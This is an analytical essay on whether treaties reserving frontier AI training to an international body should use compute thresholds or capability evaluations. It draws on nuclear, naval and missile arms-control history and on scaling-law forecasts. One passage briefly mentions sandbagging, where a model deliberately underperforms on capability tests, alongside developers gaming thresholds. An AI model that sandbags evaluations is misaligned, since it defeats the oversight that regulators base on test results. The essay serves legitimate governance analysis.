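# Input-based and capability-based criteria for reserving frontier AI development to an international body

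## What it means to reserve AI development, and two ways to draw the line

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would allow only an international body, or projects it authorises, to carry out the most dangerous development work, and leave the rest to companies, universities and governments. Work restricted in this way is a *reserved activity*. A treaty of this kind needs a rule that states can use to tell reserved work from other work. An *input criterion* bases the rule on resources, such as the computation used to train a model, the number of chips someone owns or the size of a cluster of linked chips. A *capability criterion* bases it on what a model can do, as shown in tests or judged by experts.

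### The division of 1946

The precedent is an American plan for atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The authority would have exclusive jurisdiction over raw materials, plants that make bomb material, and research on explosives. Nations and their citizens could do everything else under licence, with minimal inspection.

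*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of bomb-making, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". Those problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. Safe activities were those that physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever their operators intended. The consultants put radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors in this class and, with more hesitation, certain power reactors. They exempted quantities of material too small to matter for a bomb.

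The consultants considered a monopoly over the whole field but thought it would be "hard to live under". They also rejected the opposite course, in which nations would keep their mines and reactors while inspectors checked that they used them peacefully. A reactor that makes power can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to determine the owner's intentions, and national rivalry gave every owner a reason to cheat.

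The consultants proposed changing what counts as an offence. If the authority is the only lawful owner of uranium mines, anyone else who opens one has broken the agreement, whatever the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light", and the consultants reasoned in the same way about a plutonium-producing reactor. An inspector then has to prove only that the activity took place, not what it was for. In April, the State Department (1946) described the safe operations as those safe by the nature of the plant, the materials and "the ease of inspection and control". How easily an outsider could check an activity was therefore part of the reason for classing it as safe or dangerous.

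The authority would also do the dangerous work itself, including mining, running reactors and studying explosives, because the consultants expected a body with only police functions to fall behind and miss new dangers. They also expected the line between dangerous and safe work to move, and wrote that an agency unable to re-examine it could not deserve confidence. The reserved part was substantial. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from inside the monopoly, and the safe power reactors needed fuel that only the dangerous plants could make.

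### What an AI equivalent would reserve

No state has handed AI development to an international body, but researchers have discussed parts of such a plan. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues list functions that an international institution might perform, including developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and controlling inputs. They cite the Atomic Development Authority as one precedent. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches a joint project of the United States and its allies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites, absorb the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. This would concentrate frontier development among allies, but would not yet be an international monopoly.

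Applied in full to AI, the 1946 scheme would reserve the training of models beyond the agreed line. It would also have to reserve any further training that could push an existing model across that line, because the consultants classed a plant as dangerous if minor changes could turn it to bomb production. It would not reserve small and specialised models, the use of existing models, or most academic research.

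Computing hardware is the obvious counterpart to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips from buyers. Computing power can be measured, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in chipmaking. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. On supply concentration, Belfield reports that the dual-use nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

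The nuclear analogy is weaker for deciding which activities are safe. An atomic bomb requires fissile material, so a tracer laboratory could be called safe. Nobody has established an amount of computation below which a model cannot be dangerous, and Sastry and colleagues list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of governing AI through compute. Mistakes are also harder to undo with AI, because a state can close a mine it should never have licensed but cannot recall copies of a model once they have spread.

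The European Union's AI Act uses both kinds of criterion. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the Act defines a category of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is a capability criterion, and it moves as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is an input criterion. Both criteria trigger duties of notification and testing, but neither reserves development to a particular body. A treaty could also define a capability in absolute terms, for example by reserving any model able to break into a well-defended power grid without human help.

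### Measuring an input

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed and so completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand such chips would reach that total in ten minutes. A limit on total FLOP therefore restricts the size of the job, however long it takes. A limit on FLOP/s restricts the speed of the machine, which its owner might use to train one large model or many small ones, or only to run existing models. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set reporting thresholds of both kinds, one at 10^26 operations for a training run and another for the speed of a computing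 cluster.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined speed. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so 3,000 A100s make about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030, and wrote that it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power.

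A language model goes through several stages, each with its own amount of computation. In *pre-training*, the developer trains the model at massive scale on a simple task, usually predicting the next word. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines *post-training* as all training outside pre-training. In this stage, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools, and improves particular skills such as coding. *Inference* is running the finished model, and it does not count towards training compute.

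Before any chip starts work, a developer can estimate the training compute from two numbers:

**training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first runs the text forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters to process a given token, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula only to the active parameters.

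Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one. Before training began, Meta's engineers could have calculated that a model of this size would stay below 10^25 FLOP only if they stopped at about 4.1 trillion tokens. They would have needed more than the model's size to work this out, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. In the *UberWeb* table, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.7 × 10^24.

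An outsider who does not know a model's design can estimate its total training compute from the hardware. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats one of the Commission's examples, in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per chip per second, roughly half of an H100's peak. Real training runs never reach the peak, so anyone who estimates compute from chip hours has to assume a rate of use, and the estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption.

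Drafters must also choose which training compute to count. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so each version would need a new count. They concede that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving it out may be tolerable for a notification rule, but under a reservation it would leave a good deal of capability outside the count, especially since the 1 per cent estimate dates from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and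 reward) after pre-training.

### Why nobody can calculate a capability

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. It may be a benchmark, which is a standard set of scored questions or tasks, or red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for a particular ability. The result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools or extra training. A success shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure testers cannot be sure whether the model lacks it or they did not try hard enough.

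Developers can calculate training compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens, but no formula can tell them from those numbers whether a model will be able to design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from compute to risk, and each link weakens the inference. More compute goes with lower *loss*, the model's average error in prediction, regularly enough that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, but unevenly. Some skills appear to arrive suddenly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Capability is only loosely related to risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

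Meta's Llama paper describes giving pre-trained models a short final phase of training on the practice sets of two mathematics benchmarks. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out problems by 24.0 per cent on one benchmark and 6.4 per cent on the other, but hardly improved the 405-billion-parameter model's scores. The formula for training compute cannot be used to predict which model would benefit.

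Developers do forecast capabilities by training small models and extrapolating to large ones, as Meta did to choose its mix of data. But Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts still highly unreliable, given how much forecasters disagree. They also advise regulators against using *effective compute* for now. This hybrid measure adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods, but it has the same problem because someone must choose a performance test and apply it to a finished model.

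### A trigger for scrutiny is not a reservation

Most published arguments for compute thresholds defend them as a first filter, and Heim and Koessler's is the most developed. They argue that compute is easy to measure and available early but is a crude proxy for risk, so a regulator should use it to find models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide on safeguards. Their general principle is that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less definitive requirements. A reservation is about as burdensome and definitive as a requirement can be, because it bars anyone on the wrong side of the line from doing the work at all.

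PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that when a model crosses the 10^25 compute threshold in Europe, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and document its compute estimate. The provider must then also evaluate the model, assess its risks and meet security requirements. If the model is harmless, these duties are a real but unnecessary expense, mostly in paperwork and staff time. The provider keeps the model, however, and may argue that it poses no systemic risk. If the argument succeeds, the extra duties no longer apply.

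A reservation has no such remedy, because the provider's best evidence would be tests on the trained model, and the rule forbids the training. A developer could apply for permission in advance, which might be enough for plainly specialised work. A similar problem arises in the Commission's guidelines, which use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that models above this threshold are excluded if they serve only a narrow purpose, such as weather forecasting or transcription. It is much harder to show before training that a general model will be harmless than to show from a model's design and data that it will forecast the weather.

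A reservation set too low bars everyone outside the authority from harmless work. Setting it too high is worse than setting too high a threshold that only triggers scrutiny, because the dangerous work remains lawful and inspectors have no violation to cite. Llama 3.1 405B shows how much a factor of ten can matter. For Meta, using 10^25 rather than 10^26 as a trigger for scrutiny would mean some additional filings and tests. A reservation at 10^25 would have forbidden the model, while one at 10^26 would have let Meta train it and publish it for anyone to download, as Meta did.

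The case for compute as a first filter therefore does not by itself justify using compute as the boundary of a reservation, but further premises could. Belfield argues that regulators who wait for evidence of capability may be too late, because serious harm or theft of the model can happen before they have it. Heim and Koessler allow stricter rules where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich firms. Sastry and colleagues would confine compute-based controls to risks that justify acting in advance. Each of these premises can support a reservation, but a treaty's advocates would have to show that it holds at the compute threshold they propose.

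### Four questions for any line

A state that gives up an activity will want to verify that its rivals have done the same. Heim and Koessler favour compute for this purpose because a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design, whereas anyone checking a capability must have access to the model or run the tests. But they are discussing a regulator that oversees companies under its own law. Between hostile states, the harder problem is finding chips or data centres that a government has never declared.

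An input criterion can be applied before training, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance. It can therefore forbid a run from starting, as the 1946 plan forbade opening a mine. Evaluations require at least a partly trained model, so a capability criterion must either rely on a forecast or let the run begin and then stop it midway.

Developers can game both compute thresholds and capability evaluations. Heim and Koessler call compute hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts it without changing methods gets a weaker model. But developers can also move work to where the threshold doesn't count it. For example, Meta used its largest model to improve its smaller ones in post-training, and the formula for training compute, applied to a small model, leaves out what was used for the large one. In evaluations, a company may choose convenient tests,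 and the company may make its model underperform or the model may do so deliberately on its own, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

The two criteria deal differently with the delay between an activity and the capability it produces. The consultants of 1946 were willing to call some power reactors safe partly because a state that diverted the fuel would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons, which would give others time to respond. A frontier training run takes months, and later post-training can add abilities to a model that has already passed its tests. People may also take time to discover that a model has acquired a dangerous capability, a delay called the *recognition lag*. A capability criterion takes effect only after this lag. An input criterion can apply to a training run without waiting for that discovery, but whoever sets the threshold has to rely on the capabilities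 people have so far recognised in earlier models. Training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate holds, a compute threshold set today will in two years permit models as capable as those that now take ten times as much compute.

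## How earlier arms agreements used input limits and performance limits

### Denatured plutonium

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) classed some power reactors as safe because of *denaturing*, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope (a chemically identical form of the same element) to make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel. According to the report, no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. The report described the discovery of such a method as unlikely but did not rule it out, and gave denaturing as an example of why the authority would have to keep reconsidering the line between safe and dangerous activities.

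Twelve days after the report came out, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists. Two of them, Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the report. The scientists said that with some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but would not prevent one. Building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants already existed.

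For plutonium, the denaturant was the isotope plutonium-240. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the idea to a wartime failure. Los Alamos had planned a gun-type bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, and the pieces would come together so slowly that a stray neutron would start the chain reaction early and most of the explosive yield would be lost. The laboratory abandoned the design in July 1944 and turned to implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium much faster. Plutonium from power reactors contains a good deal of plutonium-240, so people came to regard it as denatured.

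Implosion had largely removed the obstacle before the consultants wrote. In 1976, a research team that included Jones found two declassified memos from 1945 on the Nagasaki bomb. According to one of them, even if a neutron started the reaction at the worst possible moment, the bomb would yield about one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT). Jones estimates that the lethal area of such an explosion would be about 30 per cent of that at Hiroshima. He has campaigned against plutonium fuel for most of his career, but US officials have confirmed his main point. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a successful 1962 test in Nevada that yielded less than 20 kilotons. In *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), the department states that virtually any mixture of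 plutonium isotopes can be used to make a weapon, though some are less convenient.

The government kept the 1962 result secret until July 1977. In the meantime, France sold Japan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and agreed to sell another to Pakistan. West Germany agreed to sell one to Brazil. Jones reports that German officials defended their sale by claiming that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 per cent plutonium-240. The United States had been making weapons from plutonium that contained considerably more since the early 1950s. The sales to Pakistan and Brazil were never completed, and Jones credits the disclosures with adding to the pressure against them.

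Some specialists still disagree. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi calls heavily irradiated reactor plutonium "effectively demilitarized", by which he means unsuitable for weapons of military quality. The Department of Energy accepts that such plutonium complicates the design, manufacture and storage of weapons, but it tested only whether the material would explode at all. A treaty's drafters have to decide whether to restrict only plutonium suitable for military-quality weapons or any plutonium that can be made to explode. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, chose the second, more cautious approach. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes in his foreword to Jones's book that the agency consulted the nuclear-weapon states and declined to exempt reactor-grade plutonium.

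### Significant quantities and conversion times

IAEA safeguards are based on a measured input, the quantity of nuclear material. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that the material could be made into a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

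The agency combines these amounts with a *conversion time*, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that this excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. From the conversion times the IAEA derives detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit. Its standard values are:

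| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors therefore visit more often when a state's material needs less work to be made into weapon parts. But for the most dangerous materials, the target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to convert them. A government that took plutonium oxide just after a monthly inspection could finish making metal weapon parts before the next one.

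Jones gives the example of Japan, which held more than 300 significant quantities of plutonium (about 2.7 tonnes) as pure nitrate or oxide. He estimates that Japan could turn this into weapon cores within days or weeks, whereas building and running a reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium would take three to five years. Counting the stockpile accurately does not lengthen the time needed to turn it into cores. Jones would therefore ban reprocessing plants and plutonium fuel in states without nuclear weapons. This would set the limit at an earlier activity, as the consultants of 1946 did when they reserved uranium mining.

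The quantities are also disputable because they depend on assumptions about the bomb designer's skill. Critics have asked the IAEA to cut them about eightfold. An input limit of this kind depends on a judgement about capability, so it becomes too high as weapon design improves, even though inspectors can still weigh the plutonium exactly.

Inspectors can measure only the plutonium they know about. Heinonen thinks the IAEA would very probably detect the sudden removal of a large amount of declared spent fuel, but he calls finding secret installations its "Achilles heel". The agency relied heavily on intelligence from member states about the reactor at Al Kibar in Syria and the enrichment plant at Fordow in Iran.

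### The cruisers of the Washington treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited warships by tonnage and gun calibre. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and, separately, of aircraft carriers. It set no total for cruisers but limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The British negotiators wanted a cap high enough to keep their new Hawkins-class cruisers, which were just under 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns.

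Most cruisers of the First World War had been far smaller than the 10,000-ton cap set by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the treaty, all five navies built cruisers close to the cap, because a smaller one might have to fight a 10,000-ton ship. The treaty stopped the race in battleships, and the signatories scrapped many of them, but competition moved to cruisers, whose total tonnage was not limited. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits to that total. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which set separate allowances for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches.

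Japan then built four Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and counted them in the lighter category. Its designers had planned the gun mountings to take 8-inch guns later, and the navy fitted them in 1939 and 1940, after Japan had left the treaty system. Japan also used a gap in the rules for carriers. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the carrier *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons to keep it out of the national total. The London treaty closed this gap while the ship was under construction.

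Governments declared the displacement of their ships to one another, and no inspector checked the figures. The declarations used a common definition that counted crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. Foreign naval attachés could estimate a ship's length and count its guns, but they could not weigh it. Japan's Myoko-class cruisers exceeded the cap by roughly a tenth, and Italy's Zara class exceeded it by more.

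Like the cruiser rule, a compute threshold for each training run would limit the size of each run but not the number of runs, and developers would have a reason to stay just below it. The Mogami class is also a close parallel to post-training. Each ship met the limit for lighter cruisers when it entered service, and a later refit, much cheaper than a new ship, gave it the guns of the heavier class.

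### The 150-kiloton test limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. This was a performance limit because it applied to the size of the explosion, whatever material or design produced it. The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, and in the last weeks before then the United States carried out a series of larger tests, including one that it reported as between 500 and 1,000 kilotons. After that date, designers could still test a bigger weapon at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield.

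Each side judged the other's tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert a signal into a yield with a formula of this kind:

**magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)**

The constants depend on the rock under the test site. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the older, colder mantle beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits waves well. In one widely used pair of formulas, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81 for Nevada, while for Semipalatinsk they are 4.45 and 0.75. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk then has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of more than 450 kilotons and report a test at three times the limit.

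American analysts had calibrated their methods mainly on American tests, and they argued for years about how large a correction to make for the Soviet site. The negotiators had foreseen this problem, and a protocol to the treaty required each side to give the other the geology of its test sites and the yields of past explosions for calibration, but only after both had ratified, which did not happen until 1990. In 1985, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, reviewed the evidence in 1988 and found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

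Even with the right formula, a seismic estimate was uncertain by about a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. In 1974 the parties had agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, but they had no shared method for telling a slight breach from a serious one.

The United States and the Soviet Union resolved their dispute over test yields by measuring together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's tests when the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. Sastry and colleagues cite the experiment as a model for AI, where governments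 could run pilot studies of compute measurement before they rely on it. Capability evaluations arguably need a joint trial even more, because two laboratories that use different prompts and tools may get different scores from the same model, just as explosions of the same yield produced different seismic magnitudes in different rock.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both countries also had thousands of anti-aircraft weapons, some of which might be able to hit a missile. To keep these from becoming missile defences, Article VI forbade both countries to give them the capability to counter strategic missiles or to test them "in an ABM mode". The test clause mattered more in practice, because satellites and radars could observe a test but neither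 side could look inside the other's equipment to judge what it was capable of.

The treaty did not define the phrase. The American delegation issued its own statement with examples, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile. The statement exempted radars used only to monitor a test range for safety or to take measurements. In 1973 and 1974, American observers concluded that a Soviet SA-5 air-defence radar had tracked strategic missiles in flight. Soviet officials replied that they had used the radar for these exempted purposes. The activity stopped soon after Washington complained, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a more detailed, confidential definition.

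The question returned in the 1990s, when the United States developed defences that were meant for shorter-range missiles but overlapped in performance with ABM systems. In 1997, negotiators agreed to replace part of the verbal test with numbers. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second would comply if nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The agreement never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

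The treaty also contained an input limit. The parties agreed not to deploy large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. The limit exempted early-warning radars on the edge of a country's territory and radars that tracked objects in space. In 1983, American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The radar's size was obvious from orbit, but its legality also depended on its purpose, which the two governments disputed until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

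The consultants of 1946 had wanted to avoid this kind of dispute about purpose. An AI treaty that exempted large training runs for medicine or weather forecasting would lead to the same dispute, unless inspectors could check a run's purpose from the model's data and design. The "ABM mode" clause has a different weakness, because it depends on tests that rivals can see. Missile flights are visible from a distance, but when a company tests a model's ability to attack computer networks, it can do so in a closed data centre where outsiders see nothing.

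### Compute and uranium

Critics of the comparison argue that AI differs from nuclear technology more than it resembles it. Fissile material has few uses besides weapons and reactors, whereas the same chips can train a model to discover drugs, write advertisements or plan an attack. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear programmes have a clear boundary between civil and military work, because a country can run power reactors without reprocessing plutonium or enriching uranium to bomb grade. No comparable "mode" separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. The objection is sound for AI, but the nuclear boundary was less firm than it implies. Japan reprocesses plutonium for reactor fuel, and governments disagreed for decades about whether that plutonium could make a bomb.

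AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which succeeds only if its members hold something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. It argues that chips do not meet this condition, because smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia processors into China and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. It also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, and that freely available models slightly behind the best may be enough for most military and criminal purposes. If so, restricting only the most advanced training would leave much of the danger uncontrolled.

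Sastry and colleagues give the most detailed defence of the comparison, but they concede several differences. They point out that a chip corresponds to the centrifuge that enriches uranium, not to the uranium itself. Chips are also not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. The most serious difference, in their account, is that someone who copies a trained model no longer needs the compute that produced it, whereas building a bomb from a copied design still requires fissile material.

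Sastry and colleagues reply to the concern about harmless uses that the controls need not affect most computing. They estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. This answers the fear that a compute limit would burden ordinary users, but a reservation would still bar harmless training runs above the limit. They also note that nuclear governance dealt with a valuable dual-use technology too. Governments kept accounts of material from the mine onwards and monitored enrichment capacity because it determined how quickly a state could build a bomb. Power reactors spread, but few countries acquired nuclear weapons. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks that nuclear-style governance may suit AI if the dangerous systems need substantial resources and depend on physical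 assets that can be monitored, and that other models fit better otherwise.

The remaining objection is that a given amount of compute yields more capability each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon is more stable. Defenders of compute limits largely agree. Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to erode many compute controls, and describe the controls as a way to influence when a capability spreads and to gain time to prepare defences. Better weapon designs also reduced the amount of plutonium needed, but slowly. Critics of the IAEA wanted an eightfold cut in its threshold quantities of nuclear material after decades of use. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues cite, a compute threshold would need a cut of that size in less than two years.

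Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. A national regulator might manage this, but rival states have taken much longer to revise or clarify treaty limits. The naval powers needed eight years to agree on cruiser totals, the nuclear powers needed sixteen to agree on how to measure a nuclear test, and the ABM parties needed twenty-five to agree on numerical criteria for a missile test. A treaty that sets a compute limit would therefore need either a schedule of reductions agreed at the start or an authority that can lower the limit without a new negotiation.

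## Statistical studies of how training compute relates to capability

A government that agrees to a compute limit relies on a forecast that, until the parties next revise the limit, training runs below it will not produce the dangerous capabilities the treaty reserves. Researchers have tested such forecasts by comparing the training compute of existing models with their test scores, and by measuring how quickly developers learn to reach the same scores with less compute.

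### Scaling laws

The most regular relationship is the scaling law between training compute and loss, a model's average error in prediction. Researchers obtain such a law by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. DeepMind researchers published a well-known version in 2022:

**loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain in a model of any size, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms shrink slowly as the developer enlarges the model and adds data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a loss of about 1.82. With ten times as much compute, and a model and dataset each about 3.2 times larger, the loss would be 1.78. The constants come from much smaller models and different text, so these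 figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker also points out that researchers have had trouble replicating some scaling results, and that many are based on fewer than 100 models.

A developer can therefore estimate before a run that ten times the compute will cut the loss by about 2 per cent, but the formula doesn't predict what new abilities the model will have. Very large increases in compute have nonetheless brought obvious improvements. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI used about 70 times more for each model than for the one before. The essay treats this as a sign of how inefficient scaling is. If every clear advance took 70 times more compute, a treaty's compute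 limit would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could misjudge a run's compute by a factor of two and still be right about whether it exceeded the limit.

### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers add a second step to predict skills from loss. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes a test of this approach on 11 model designs in 36 sizes, with training compute that varied by a factor of about 100,000. The researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. To check the method, they set aside the larger models' results and predicted them from those of the smaller models.

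Owen (2024) predicted the scores of models with ten times more compute. Forecasts of the average score over a broad set of tasks were off by 6 percentage points, while forecasts for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points. More than half of the individual forecasts came within 10 per cent, so a minority of large errors accounts for much of that 18-point average.

A treaty would reserve models because of particular skills, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, so the error for individual tasks matters more. The true error may also be larger than estimated. Epoch's researchers found that the method works only if some models have already made progress on a task, because a curve fitted only to very low scores does not show where the steep part begins. This is a problem for any dangerous skill that no existing model has, since all the available scores are very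 low.

Forecasts of average performance across many tasks also leave a wide range of possible compute limits. In 2023 Epoch AI expected models to pass the human level on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and gave about a 90 per cent chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26. These figures differ by a factor of eight, nearly as much as the European and former American thresholds do. Even if negotiators had agreed on which score was dangerous, they could not have used the forecast to choose between the two figures.

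Later work has refined the method. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities report that the usual formulas for loss cannot accurately model performance on tasks. They also predict in two steps, using a "ladder" of small models that take little compute to train. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) starts instead from a model's release date. It uses the date to predict the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two models, and then uses the rating to predict scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Because the release date reflects both compute and better methods, a government could use this kind of forecast to anticipate when a capability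 may arrive, but not to set a compute limit.

### Whether skills appear suddenly

Researchers call a skill *emergent* if small models lack it, larger models have it, and its appearance could not be predicted from the small models' scores. Hooker regards emergence as evidence that scaling laws do not hold for particular skills. Other researchers reply that the jump in scores may come from how a test is scored.

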